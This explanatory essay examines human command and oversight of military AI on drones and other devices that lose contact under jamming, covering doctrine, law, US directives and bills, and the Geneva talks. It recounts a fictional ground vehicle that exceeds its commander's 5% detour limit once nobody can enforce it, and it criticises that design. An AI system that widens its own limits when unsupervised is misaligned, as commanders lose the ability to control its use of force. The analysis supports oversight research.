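# Human Command and Control of Military AI on Distributed and Disconnected Devices

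## Command, control and AI on disconnected devices

Command and control is the military term for the authority to direct armed forces and the means of directing them. Until recently, the subordinates receiving orders were nearly always people. Armed forces now put artificial intelligence (AI) on drones, ground vehicles, munitions and portable computers, and some of these machines keep working when no headquarters can reach them. Commanders still need the machines to serve the purpose of the operation (intent), a human to supervise the use of force (oversight), and a record from which someone can later establish what happened and why (traceability). A radio link can serve all three needs while it holds, and much of the difficulty comes from losing it.

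### Command and control

The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024), its basic doctrine on the subject, defines command as a commander's lawful authority over subordinates through rank or assignment. Command carries responsibility for the outcome, and accountability for it even when the commander was not personally at fault. The doctrine defines control as authority over part of a force's activities, including responsibility for implementing orders. In practice, control consists of giving direction and getting feedback, with the information and communications needed for both. Put more simply, command is the authority and responsibility to decide what a force is to achieve and at what risk, and control is how a commander directs, monitors and corrects what the force does. For example, an officer exercises command when she decides to take a bridge by dawn and accepts the likely losses.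 Her staff exercise control for her when they track the advance and redirect the artillery.

Armed forces treat command and control differently where machines are concerned. NATO's doctrine for the conduct of operations describes command as an "intrinsically deliberate, human activity". Its commanders may delegate authority, but no more than they received, and they always retain responsibility. The Australian Defence Force's *ADF Concept for Command and Control of the Future Force* (2019), which looks beyond 2035, applied the distinction to AI, saying that machines cannot command but may perform control functions for human operators or alongside them. That position has lasted better than the paper's proposal to redefine control as something that a person or machine without command authority could exercise. The 2024 doctrine kept the older wording, in which control belongs to a commander,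 so the idea of a machine "controller" remains a proposal.

### Mission command and the commander's intent

A commander can try to reduce the uncertainty of war with detailed plans and close supervision, which the Australian Defence Force calls prescriptive command. Under mission command, at the other end of the force's spectrum, the superior states the purpose and limits and leaves the method to subordinates. In practice, commanders mix the two. When General John Monash was preparing the Australian attack on the French village of Hamel in 1918, he let his subordinates overrule his preferred order of attack, but he insisted that everyone keep to the single plan once the fighting began.

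Mission command originated in Prussia. The historian David Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, traces it to 1858, when Prince William became regent and had Albrecht von Roon reorganise the army. A cabinet order that December told generals to oppose "premature intervention by superiors", which stopped junior officers from learning independence. In the wars of 1864 to 1871, young officers often acted without waiting for orders, and sometimes made up for their superiors' mistakes. Opponents feared that an army of independent officers could no longer concentrate its troops and fire. The field manual of 1888 favoured independence, and the word *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics", appeared in print in the following decade.

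As radio improved between the world wars, German officers asked whether the problem that mission command solved still existed to the same extent. Stahel reports that Marco Sigg's study of three German divisions in the Second World War, mostly on the defensive, found little independent action at the lower levels, partly because better communications let superiors lead closely. A 1944 training document put adherence to orders at 95% and deviation at 5%. Senior generals, by contrast, used their freedom to pursue their own ambitions, at times against the intent of their orders. This evidence suggests that the need for independence depended a good deal on the quality of communications, and that granting it did not guarantee that officers would follow the intent of their orders, even when they shared the same training.

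Western armies adopted mission command after 1945 because they had concluded from German victories that it suited fluid and uncertain combat, according to *Moltke's Mission Command Philosophy*, a study of the Prussian chief of staff Helmuth von Moltke. It has featured in US Army doctrine since 1982, as Bickers notes in a review of Donald Vandergriff's book *Adopting Mission Command*, but Vandergriff holds that the army remains too centralised to practise it. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022) made mission command one of four key tenets and summed it up as "centralized intent and decentralized execution". For *Multinational Mission Command*, Sjøgren and Nilsson (2025) interviewed 33 senior NATO leaders about the change and found that commanders of multinational forces lack some of the means that a national army uses to make the doctrine habitual. NATO also warns that real-time communications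 make it easier for commanders to micromanage.

What holds a scattered force together under mission command is the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state, meant to guide action when no new orders arrive. The Australian Defence Force gives each part a distinct job:

- **Purpose** is the broader reason for the operation, tied to what the next commander up wants to achieve.
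- **Method** is a brief account of what the force as a whole must accomplish, without instructions on how each unit is to do it.
- **End state** is the set of conditions that should exist when the operation ends.

Suppose a company has orders to secure a road so that civilians can leave a besieged town. The purpose is to get the civilians out, the method is to hold the high ground along the route until they have passed, and the end state is that the last vehicle has crossed the river and the company has withdrawn. If the lieutenant in front finds the road mined and a farm track open, she can work out from the purpose that the track will do, even though the order never mentioned it. Under Australian doctrine, the commander should write the intent personally, keep it to a few brief paragraphs and deliver it face to face where possible, so that subordinates can ask what it means. They then give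 a "backbrief", explaining the task as they understand it, so the commander can catch a misunderstanding before anyone sets off.

### Edge devices and broken links

An edge device is a computer in the field, such as one inside a drone, that runs AI itself and does not depend on a data centre. The "edge" is the outer part of a network, where the sensors are. A drone that streams video to a distant server for analysis is not an edge device in this sense, because it loses the analysis when the stream stops. A device is operating disconnected when its link to human supervisors is down, intermittent or too slow to use. For example, a warning that arrives two minutes late may not help an operator who has thirty seconds to stop an attack.

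Links fail for several reasons, only some of them caused by an enemy. A jammer floods a receiver with noise on the frequencies it is using. Radio signals weaken steeply with distance, so a weak jammer close to a drone can drown out a powerful transmitter far away. Jamming acts on receivers, so a link can fail in only one direction. Operators may still see a drone's video after the drone has stopped receiving their commands. Satellite navigation signals are very faint and also easy to jam, so a device may lose its position fix as well as its command link. Hills and buildings block most of the frequencies that carry video, and at long range so does the curve of the earth. Satellites can relay signals past these obstacles, but forces then depend on the satellites, and NATO expects that losing them would degrade precision warfare.

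Forces also go out of contact on purpose. Any transmission can help an enemy find the sender, so a unit may keep radio silence, and submarines normally receive direction infrequently. Bad weather and ordinary faults can also interrupt communications, which helps explain why the Australian Defence Force tells commanders to assume that communications "will be disrupted and denied during operations". It relies on mission command when networks are badly degraded.

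Military AI does several jobs, and a lost link affects each one differently. Decision-support tools sort reports and images for human staff. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) cites public reports that the US Army's Maven Smart System cut the time needed to process satellite images for strike recommendations from 12 hours to less than a minute. It also describes DELTA, a cloud-based Ukrainian command system with an application for spotting enemy equipment in thousands of video streams at once. Staff can use such tools only while they have a network connection to them.

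Onboard navigation software can keep a drone flying without a pilot or a satellite signal, for instance by matching camera images with a stored map. Target recognition software labels objects in the sensor data, for example as a "tank", and usually gives a confidence score. Coordination software divides an area among several vehicles and reassigns the work when one drops out. It needs radio contact between the vehicles, which may continue after the longer link to the operators is lost. Autonomous weapon systems, under the US definition, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once activated. One aircraft may combine several of these functions. The recognition software that advises an operator while the link is up may also choose the target when the link is down, if its designers allow it.

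With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each action, while with a human *on the loop*, the machine acts unless a person stops it. If the communication link fails, a device with a human in the loop cannot take actions that require approval, but a device with a human on the loop can carry on because nobody can send it a veto. Its supervisor is then no longer on the loop, even if they still formally hold that role.

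### A subordinate that cannot ask

Mission command offers a partial answer for disconnected machines. An officer who cannot reach her commander is expected to depart from the plan if necessary, stay within the commander's intent, and report as soon as she can. But this permission depends on abilities and obligations that the doctrine can take for granted in people. She can interpret an order in light of what its author evidently wanted, she could have questioned it before she left, and she must answer afterwards for what she did, in court if necessary.

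After its link fails, a machine has only what its makers built into it and what someone sent it beforehand. Current AI models can restate a spoken order and point out a contradiction in it, so language is no longer the main obstacle. But a correct restatement does not establish that the software will handle an unforeseen case as the commander would have wished. The software also cannot be court-martialed, so responsibility for what it does falls to the people who built, approved and deployed it.

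*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) assesses machines against each principle of mission command, following an earlier assessment by Bunker. Its table gives "Yes" for competence and risk acceptance, and "Yes and No", depending on the context, for shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative. Mutual trust gets "No", because a commander may gain confidence in a machine but the machine cannot return it. The "Yes" for risk acceptance seems generous. Software can estimate a risk and compare it with a threshold, but in doctrine the person who accepts a risk also answers for it.

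A fictional case in the same paper illustrates the problem better than the table does. A commander sends an uncrewed ground vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to surgery, with orders to put concealment before speed and to report back with a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7%. The vehicle sends a request, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves. Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working as it would between humans, which has some appeal for a casualty evacuation. But the vehicle exceeded the 5% limit once nobody was able to enforce it. If the limit had concerned which vehicles the machine might attack, the same behaviour would have been a disaster, and the commander's review afterwards could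 not have prevented it.

Here the three aims lead to different designs. A designer who puts intent first lets the vehicle go round the tree, since the soldier needs a surgeon. One who puts oversight first makes it stop at the limit and wait, and the soldier may die. For traceability, the vehicle should keep a full record of what its sensors and software registered and transmit it often. But storage and battery power are finite, every transmission may reveal the vehicle's position, and a record kept only on board is lost if the enemy destroys the vehicle. With a working link, the commander could have approved the detour in seconds, and headquarters would have had a record of the exchange.

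Existing doctrine does not resolve the conflict. The Australian Defence Force advises tighter control over a team that has not earned much trust, which seems to describe most new machines. It also observes that prescriptive command works poorly when the flow of information breaks down. A new machine that is disconnected meets both conditions, so its commander has to exercise most of the control before it leaves.

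### An invented mission

The following sections all use one example, in which both the scenario and its round figures are invented. Twelve uncrewed aircraft spend one hour searching an area of 20 by 10 kilometres for mobile missile launchers. Two operators supervise all twelve by radio, under a commander who has approved the mission and remains responsible for it. Enemy jamming cuts the radio link for part of the hour, and neither the operators nor the commander knows beforehand when the jamming will start or how long it will last.

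Suppose that during the jamming one aircraft's recognition software labels a vehicle "launcher". The vehicle is moving and may be out of sight before the link returns. It may also be a civilian lorry with a long load. The aircraft could follow it, perhaps beyond the edge of the search area, or break off and climb to try to regain contact. It could also store the sighting and carry on searching. If it is armed and someone gave it permission beforehand, it could attack. The operators cannot choose among these options while the link is down, so what the aircraft does will follow from decisions people made before take-off.

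## What law and policy require of human judgment

The commander of the twelve aircraft cannot choose among those options on military grounds alone. The law of armed conflict governs what anyone may attack and how much care they must take, and the larger armed forces have added their own policies on weapons that choose targets. The law is much older than these policies and was written with human attackers in mind.

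### The law of armed conflict

Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the fullest statement of the rules on attacks. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A mobile missile launcher plainly qualifies, unlike a lorry carrying timber, so the first legal question for the aircraft is which kind of vehicle it has detected.

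Even when a target is correctly identified, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The law sets no numerical ratio. A launcher about to fire at a city justifies more risk to civilians than an empty one on its way to a workshop, and a school bus pulling up beside either one raises the expected harm. Software can count the people in an image, but the value of destroying the launcher at that moment depends on the rest of the battle, and the commander may have information about it that a disconnected aircraft lacks.

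The third rule, on precautions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty is the hardest to fulfill when the link is lost. If the wind lifts a tarpaulin and shows a load of timber, an operator watching the video would call off the attack. During jamming nobody can watch the video, so only the software could detect the timber.

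"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time. An argument that jamming made further checks impossible looks weak if the planners expected the jamming. The duty to take feasible precautions also applies to planners, and they chose to send an armed aircraft that would probably be unable to verify its targets.

The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* interprets the law of war as placing obligations on people, not on weapons. The law does not require a human to approve each shot. For example, a commander who knows an area well may lawfully fire a homing missile into it without supervising the missile afterward. Policy therefore mostly determines how much human involvement an autonomous weapon needs, at least until states agree on a treaty.

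### Directive 3000.09

The best-known policy is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and last rewritten in January 2023. It covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, as when a gunner picks out a tank and the missile homes in on it. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

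The design of both classes must let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), citing Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, explains that this phrase calls for human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not for manual control of it. In Sayler's example, a person assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own.

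A more concrete design rule in the directive is that a weapon should complete its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operators. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. When the link is down, it can only end the engagement. Another clause bars semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from picking new targets after they lose contact.

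An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

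Many weapons do not need senior review by these officials. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no autonomous mode. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by striking incoming missiles or other equipment, and since 2023 the exemption has also covered those that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers, are exempt too. The directive does not apply at all to unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions or cyber tools.

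In the invented mission, the directive's requirements depend on how the force equips the aircraft. If they carry only cameras, they fall outside the directive, even if their reports lead someone else to attack. If they carry missiles but cannot fire until an operator picks the target, they are semi-autonomous and do not need the senior review. If the designers add a mode that lets an aircraft attack a launcher by itself during jamming, it becomes an autonomous weapon system, even if no commander ever switches that mode on. The exemption for defensive weapons would not apply, because these aircraft search for targets to attack.

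A force that wanted to avoid the review might reply that its operators did select a target group, "launchers in this area", before take-off. The reply has some basis, but it stretches the word "specific". The phrase is closer to a description of whatever launchers turn up in 200 square kilometres over the next hour than to a specific group, such as a formation of vehicles that somebody has located.

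### The presidential order of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) describes it as an instruction to the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, and the passages that Basumallik and colleagues quote support that description. The memorandum gives the defense secretary and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise procurement to "ensure the rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models" from several vendors. It is consistent with a 9 January strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

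The same memorandum orders Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. It cites the rapid change in what AI systems can do and the need for systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That phrase may mean that a machine should not exceed its orders. It may also mean that a supplier's restrictions should not interfere with a commander's lawful orders. The second reading is plausible because the directive had featured in a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic a few months earlier.

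The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No replacement appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to use. A law from the 2024 budget cycle entitles the defence committees in Congress to a briefing on any change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions instead of starting again. The *HALO Act* (2026), a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, contains a more drastic change. It covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention, where the wording in the Pentagon's directive is "select and engage".

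Read literally, the change from "and" to "or" would make more weapons count as autonomous. An armed aircraft that labels a vehicle "launcher" and then waits for an operator's approval is semi-autonomous under the directive, but it would be autonomous under the bill because it identifies the target by itself. An ordinary homing missile might also qualify, because it engages a target without further help after a human has selected it. Schiff's wording covers software that shapes a human decision before anyone presses a button, which fills a real gap in the directive. But the category could grow to include weapons that armed forces have used for decades, and a review covering so many weapons would probably become a formality.

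### What Congress may add

Congress has used its annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, to oversee the directive. The act for fiscal year 2025 requires yearly reports through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed. The 2026 act requires written notice of any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues note a gap, since the department need not send another notice if a waiver outlasts its expected duration.

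For fiscal year 2027 the Senate Armed Services Committee went much further. It passed its draft by 18 votes to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026), and the draft reached the full Senate on 15 June as *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), with separate sections on autonomous weapons policy and on human oversight of the use of force. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), so the text is not an attempt to hold it back. The bill would put the existing review into statute and spell out what "appropriate levels of human judgment" involves, which the directive has never clearly done. The table applies the bill's main requirements to the search mission, assuming the aircraft are armed.

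| Committee requirement | In the search mission | While jamming lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision by human operators | Two operators watch twelve aircraft | Stops |
| A means of intervening or terminating | An operator calls off an attack | Stops, unless the aircraft can end the attack itself |
| Fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control | An operator takes over a faulty aircraft | Manual control stops |
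| Adequate monitoring data for controllers | Positions, labels and confidence scores reach the operators | Stops or arrives late |
| Records of target selection data and logic | Each aircraft stores the images and rules behind the label "launcher" | Continues on board |
| Criteria for verification, validation, testing and evaluation | Testers try the aircraft against a jammer | Finished before the mission |
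| Incident repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Staff file a report on the lorry that the software called a launcher | Waits until afterwards |

The four requirements that involve a person during the mission can be met only while the link works. The other three can still be met when it is jammed, but they help only the people who approve the aircraft beforehand or investigate it later, and cannot help the lorry driver at the time.

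The committee text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from Chris Coons and Jack Reed that deals with disconnected weapons more directly. The bill would require personnel to "consistently monitor" any deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI, which is impossible when an aircraft's link is jammed. However, the defense secretary may exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors after finding it safer and more reliable for its intended use than supervised alternatives. The secretary must then notify the defense committees, any one of which can block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. This is a sensible way to treat lost links because it requires a named official to justify the lack of supervision with evidence. The exemption would suit a weapon designed to fly alone better than the twelve aircraft, which are supervised for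 only part of the hour.

The Coons–Reed bill is less convincing where it tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment". It sorts weapons into two levels by danger. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to human life or safety if it malfunctions, and a Level 2 weapon poses moderate to high risk. An armed search aircraft belongs in Level 2, but that classification does not specify whether its operators must approve each target, watch a screen or only draw a boundary on a map before take-off. The bill's other conditions are more informative, since the department would have to show before fielding a weapon that its interfaces, training and tactics let people exercise judgment. Each verification would last three years and also cover "substantially similar" variants. Three years is a long time for software that may change every month, although the bill asks for fresh testing after changes.

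The committee text also drew on Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. It asks that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", a phrase from the act's title. The committee assigned the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds. If the office has too few testers to run the trials, it cannot test each system against "adaptive adversaries", as the text requires.

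The House took a lighter approach. Its draft would give the department a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and terminate a use of force. By October the full House had passed its version. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares it with the Senate committee's version.

The House Armed Services Committee released the two chambers' compromise text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, on 8 December 2026 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). It includes sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels, a repository for test and evaluation, and the leadership of the operational test office. When released, the bill had no number and still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. The committee's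 June requirements are not binding unless the final act includes them, so a programme office should check each one against the enacted text before designing to it.

### The Geneva talks and the Red Cross

Outside the United States, the main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. Its Group of Governmental Experts has spent years drafting possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons, and the drafts centre on the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The wording is a diplomatic compromise between the United States, which has long preferred "judgment", and the many other states that prefer "control". "Context-appropriate" leaves how much of either is required to be decided case by case. Drafts circulated in 2025 connected the phrase to practical measures, such as limits on target types and on an operation's duration, area and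 scale. A force can set these limits before take-off, so they are more useful for a disconnected weapon than the phrase itself.

The group's mandate expired in 2026, and a review conference met in Geneva that November to decide what came next. More than 100 states wanted new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pushed for a treaty within a year, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). But the convention works by consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) recounts that Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day and then refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise attributes the outcome to American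 and Russian opposition.

Early on Saturday 21 November the conference settled for a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the experts will go on drafting until 2028 and that whether the result should be legally binding will depend on their own recommendation. Ziegler (2026) fairly calls this a minimal consensus in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The talks have added no legal duty for someone fielding a weapon in the next two years.

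The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a special role as guardian of the law of armed conflict, wants binding rules and has published the most specific proposal. In its position of 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and for another on autonomous weapons that target human beings. Other autonomous weapons would face limits:

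- They should attack only objects that are military by nature.
- States should limit how long they operate, over what area and on what scale.
- Forces should use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- Humans must be able to supervise them effectively, and to intervene and deactivate them in time.

Under the Red Cross proposal, an armed version of the search mission would meet the condition on targets, since launchers are military by nature. Its duration of an hour and area of 200 square kilometres might or might not be limited enough. It would fail the condition on civilians, because there are lorries on the roads, and would fail the condition on supervision as soon as the jamming started. The aircraft could search during the jamming but could not attack.

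States that reject the proposal usually point to its military disadvantage, which is that an enemy who knows a jammed weapon will not fire has a strong reason to jam it. Supporters can answer that if jammed weapons do fire, an enemy who knows this can use decoys, which may put civilians at risk. Neither side can settle the dispute on principle alone, because the answer depends on how well the recognition software performs when someone is trying to fool it.

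### China, the United Kingdom and NATO

In 2018 China told the expert group that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its later definition would leave most weapons outside such a ban. A 2022 Chinese working paper described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as having five features together: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout the task, cannot be terminated once started, have indiscriminate effects, and learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. Hardly any armed force would want such a weapon. A weapon with an off switch falls outside the ban, and China called weapons that stay under human control acceptable. The paper does not make clear whether an off switch still counts when jamming has cut the link to it, so the twelve aircraft could fall on either side of the definition.

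In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence stated that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, and it opposed a new treaty. The policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can be real-time supervision or operating parameters that people set in advance, so the policy more openly allows for disconnected operation than most do. An aircraft that attacks during jamming could comply if it stays within an area and time window that an officer approved. Under the ministry's 2024 rulebook, *Dependable AI in Defence*, each defence organisation appoints a senior officer for responsible AI, whose job includes asking whether the parameters were good enough.

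NATO has no separate policy on autonomous weapons, and its members remain responsible for their own. Its 2021 AI strategy has six principles, including lawfulness, accountability and traceability. The most relevant here is "governability", which requires that people be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. The Coons–Reed bill contains almost the same wording, but neither text specifies how to deactivate an aircraft that cannot receive commands.

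These policies differ less in practice than their rhetoric suggests. Britain and the United States allow people to exercise their judgment before the mission, and China's definition implicitly permits much the same. NATO's principle assumes that people can still intervene, but it does not forbid weapons that sometimes operate beyond human intervention. Only the Red Cross would require live supervision for an attack.

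### A requirement without a mechanism

Critics complain that such rules state a goal but not the means of reaching it. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) calls the legal and ethical framework "contested and incomplete" and warns of an accountability gap, in which legal responsibility for a decision is separated from moral responsibility. The complaint fits the Geneva wording well, since that wording does not require any official to approve anything, and it also fits NATO's principles.

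The complaint that policy lacks a mechanism for ensuring human judgment is only partly right about Directive 3000.09. Three senior officials must agree before the department develops an autonomous weapon and again before it fields one. But they review a design, perhaps years before a mission, without knowing the particular terrain, jamming or vehicles the weapon will encounter. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

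There is also a case for leaving "appropriate" open to interpretation. A warship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, and requiring a human to approve every shot would prevent navies from using the automatic guns they have relied on for decades. The crew can see that the sea around them is empty, and they can switch the gun off. An aircraft searching a populated area for an hour operates under different conditions, so a single rule would probably be too strict for the ship or too lax for the aircraft.

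If the rule doesn't specify how much judgment is required, someone has to decide that for each mission, in terms the aircraft's software can apply. The software can apply a boundary given as coordinates or an expiry time given as a number, but not a phrase like "appropriate human judgment". For example, a commander might allow the aircraft to attack during jamming only in the northern half of the area, where there are no villages, and only during the first twenty minutes. Those two limits express the commander's judgment, and an outsider can ask whether they were reasonable. If the commander sends an approved weapon without setting any limits, the force may have passed every review the directive requires without anyone having judged this particular attack.

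## Deciding how much to delegate to the machine

A commander who lets the aircraft attack for twenty minutes in the northern half of the area during jamming has delegated a decision about force. She could have delegated much more, or nothing. Some writers think a person should be able to intervene while the aircraft are operating. Others think she can delegate within limits, as she does with human subordinates, and be accountable for the result.

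Either way, she should delegate function by function. Annett and Giordano (2025), two researchers at the US National Defense University writing in a personal capacity, warn in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* against calling a whole system autonomous because some of its functions are. They want forces to specify which functions are autonomous and within what limits. The search aircraft fly themselves, divide up the area, label and follow vehicles and, if armed, might attack them. A commander can sensibly let the aircraft fly themselves while keeping control of any attack.

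### Meaningful human control

The idea of "meaningful human control" came out of a worry that weapons might roam a wide area for long periods with no human supervisor. The phrase became popular without acquiring an agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues, who want to replace it, take four common conditions from earlier work by Ekelhof and Eklund:

- Operators have enough training and experience to make informed decisions about the weapon, and it gives them clear and reliable information.
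- A person can intervene in time, by changing the weapon's limits, switching it off or stopping an attack on a particular target.
- Designers and testers have made sure that the weapon behaves predictably and reliably.
- A framework of accountability covers the weapon's whole life, from the first design to its retirement.

Operators need not steer the aircraft by hand and may leave them alone, provided they understand what they are watching and have time to act. Suppose the software labels a vehicle and will fire in ten seconds unless someone objects. An operator watching six aircraft might need that long just to find the right video, so a veto button alone would not meet this condition.

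Jamming removes the ability to intervene, but the force can still meet the other three conditions before take-off. Hepworth and colleagues still consider the problem a serious defect in the concept, because constant supervision needs a constant link, which the enemy can attack. They also find it paradoxical to pursue autonomous machines and then restrict them to satisfy the requirement, because waiting for a human removes the speed that made the machines attractive.

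The argument from jamming is sound, but a supporter of human control can accept it and conclude that an aircraft nobody can stop should not attack. The Red Cross takes roughly that position, which would let some launchers escape. The argument about autonomy is weaker, because an aircraft that flies, searches and shares out the work by itself still spares its operators nearly every decision in the hour, even if it needs their approval to fire.

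### Meaningful human command

Under meaningful human command, a human may delegate action to a machine within stated intent and limits while keeping responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues propose a version in which the commander sets the purpose and the acceptable risk, and the machine works out the method within behaviour that testers have certified. The machine may also split its task and pass parts to other machines. For example, one search aircraft could assign sectors to the rest. They also suggest giving robots an equivalent of rank to show which missions each one is fit for.

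Hepworth and colleagues accept that nobody may be able to predict an AI system's actions in every circumstance of war, so their proposal gives up some of the predictability that supporters of control want. They would instead shape the system's choices through constraints and preferences. They also shift attention from the individual operator, who must be able to understand and override the machine, to the training, norms and procedures of the whole unit. In their view, this leaves no gap in responsibility, because people make a chain of decisions before deploying any such weapon.

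They are also more optimistic than Bunker about how well machines fit mission command. They keep his verdicts on trust and risk, but change his four mixed verdicts to a plain yes:

| Principle | Why they think a machine can now satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Shared understanding | It can build a working model of the mission, though not a human grasp of it |
| Commander's intent | The intent supplies goals and limits that can guide its choices |
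| Mission orders | Orders give it a result to reach and leave the method open |
| Disciplined initiative | It can solve local problems, such as a blocked track, within set bounds |

They base the four upgrades largely on their fictional casualty evacuation, which illustrates how a suitable machine would behave but is not evidence that one exists. The upgrade for shared understanding is especially hard to accept because, as they acknowledge, researchers have measured such understanding only on the human side, and nobody has defined it for the machine.

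Unlike a lieutenant, a machine cannot care about the purpose of an order or trust the officer who gave it. A sceptic can therefore object that "commanding" a machine means having lost control of it. Hepworth and colleagues reply that the commander's confidence in the machine may be enough if the machine is reliable, its limits are clear and humans keep oversight. Commanders already rely on missiles, which cannot trust them.

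That reply works only while the limits hold, and in the casualty story they don't. When the vehicle can't get its message through, it relaxes the commander's constraints, which Hepworth and colleagues call a "failsafe-mode action at a higher level of autonomy". Engineers normally use "fail-safe" for a design in which a fault leaves the machine less able to do harm. If a machine gains freedom when it loses its link, an enemy can cause that by jamming the link. On the search mission, the enemy could influence when armed aircraft start to ignore their boundary. The sceptic is right about this version of command, but the objection is much weaker if a lost link can never widen the limits.

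Soldiers may also misread a machine that seems to behave like a comrade. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because a software quirk makes it favour a familiar beacon. The soldiers could easily believe it has bonded with him. People who make this mistake may delegate more to the machine than its record justifies.

### Advance control directives

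The term "meaningful human command" comes from an earlier chapter of the same name by the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt (2023). She relies less on the machine's initiative and more on an advance control directive, a document in which accountable people agree, before the mission, what an autonomous system is authorised to do and within what limits. It applies when they cannot intervene. Her less controversial examples include robots looking for trapped miners and software that counters cyber attacks. She argues that if any weapons that choose their own targets are justified, they should have such a directive, but she does not argue that any are.

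Devitt's model is the advance care directive in medicine. Since the 1970s, patients have used these documents to refuse treatments they would not want near the end of life, such as tube feeding. A directive carries more legal weight if the patient was well informed and discussed it with doctors more than once. Devitt applies the same test to officers. A commander is morally responsible for a directive only if she was free to refuse it, could foresee its likely consequences and was capable of the job. If her staff gave her partial information to suit their own agenda, she has not met those conditions.

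Devitt admits that the medical record is discouraging. Care directives have helped some patients, including some with dementia, but much of the evidence shows no link between directives and the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover every way it might develop. War is no easier to predict. She answers that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions that planners can foresee, and that the machine cannot change its mind about the agreement. Her first point is a good argument for narrow directives. The second is less reassuring, because the machine may keep following a directive that no longer fits the situation.

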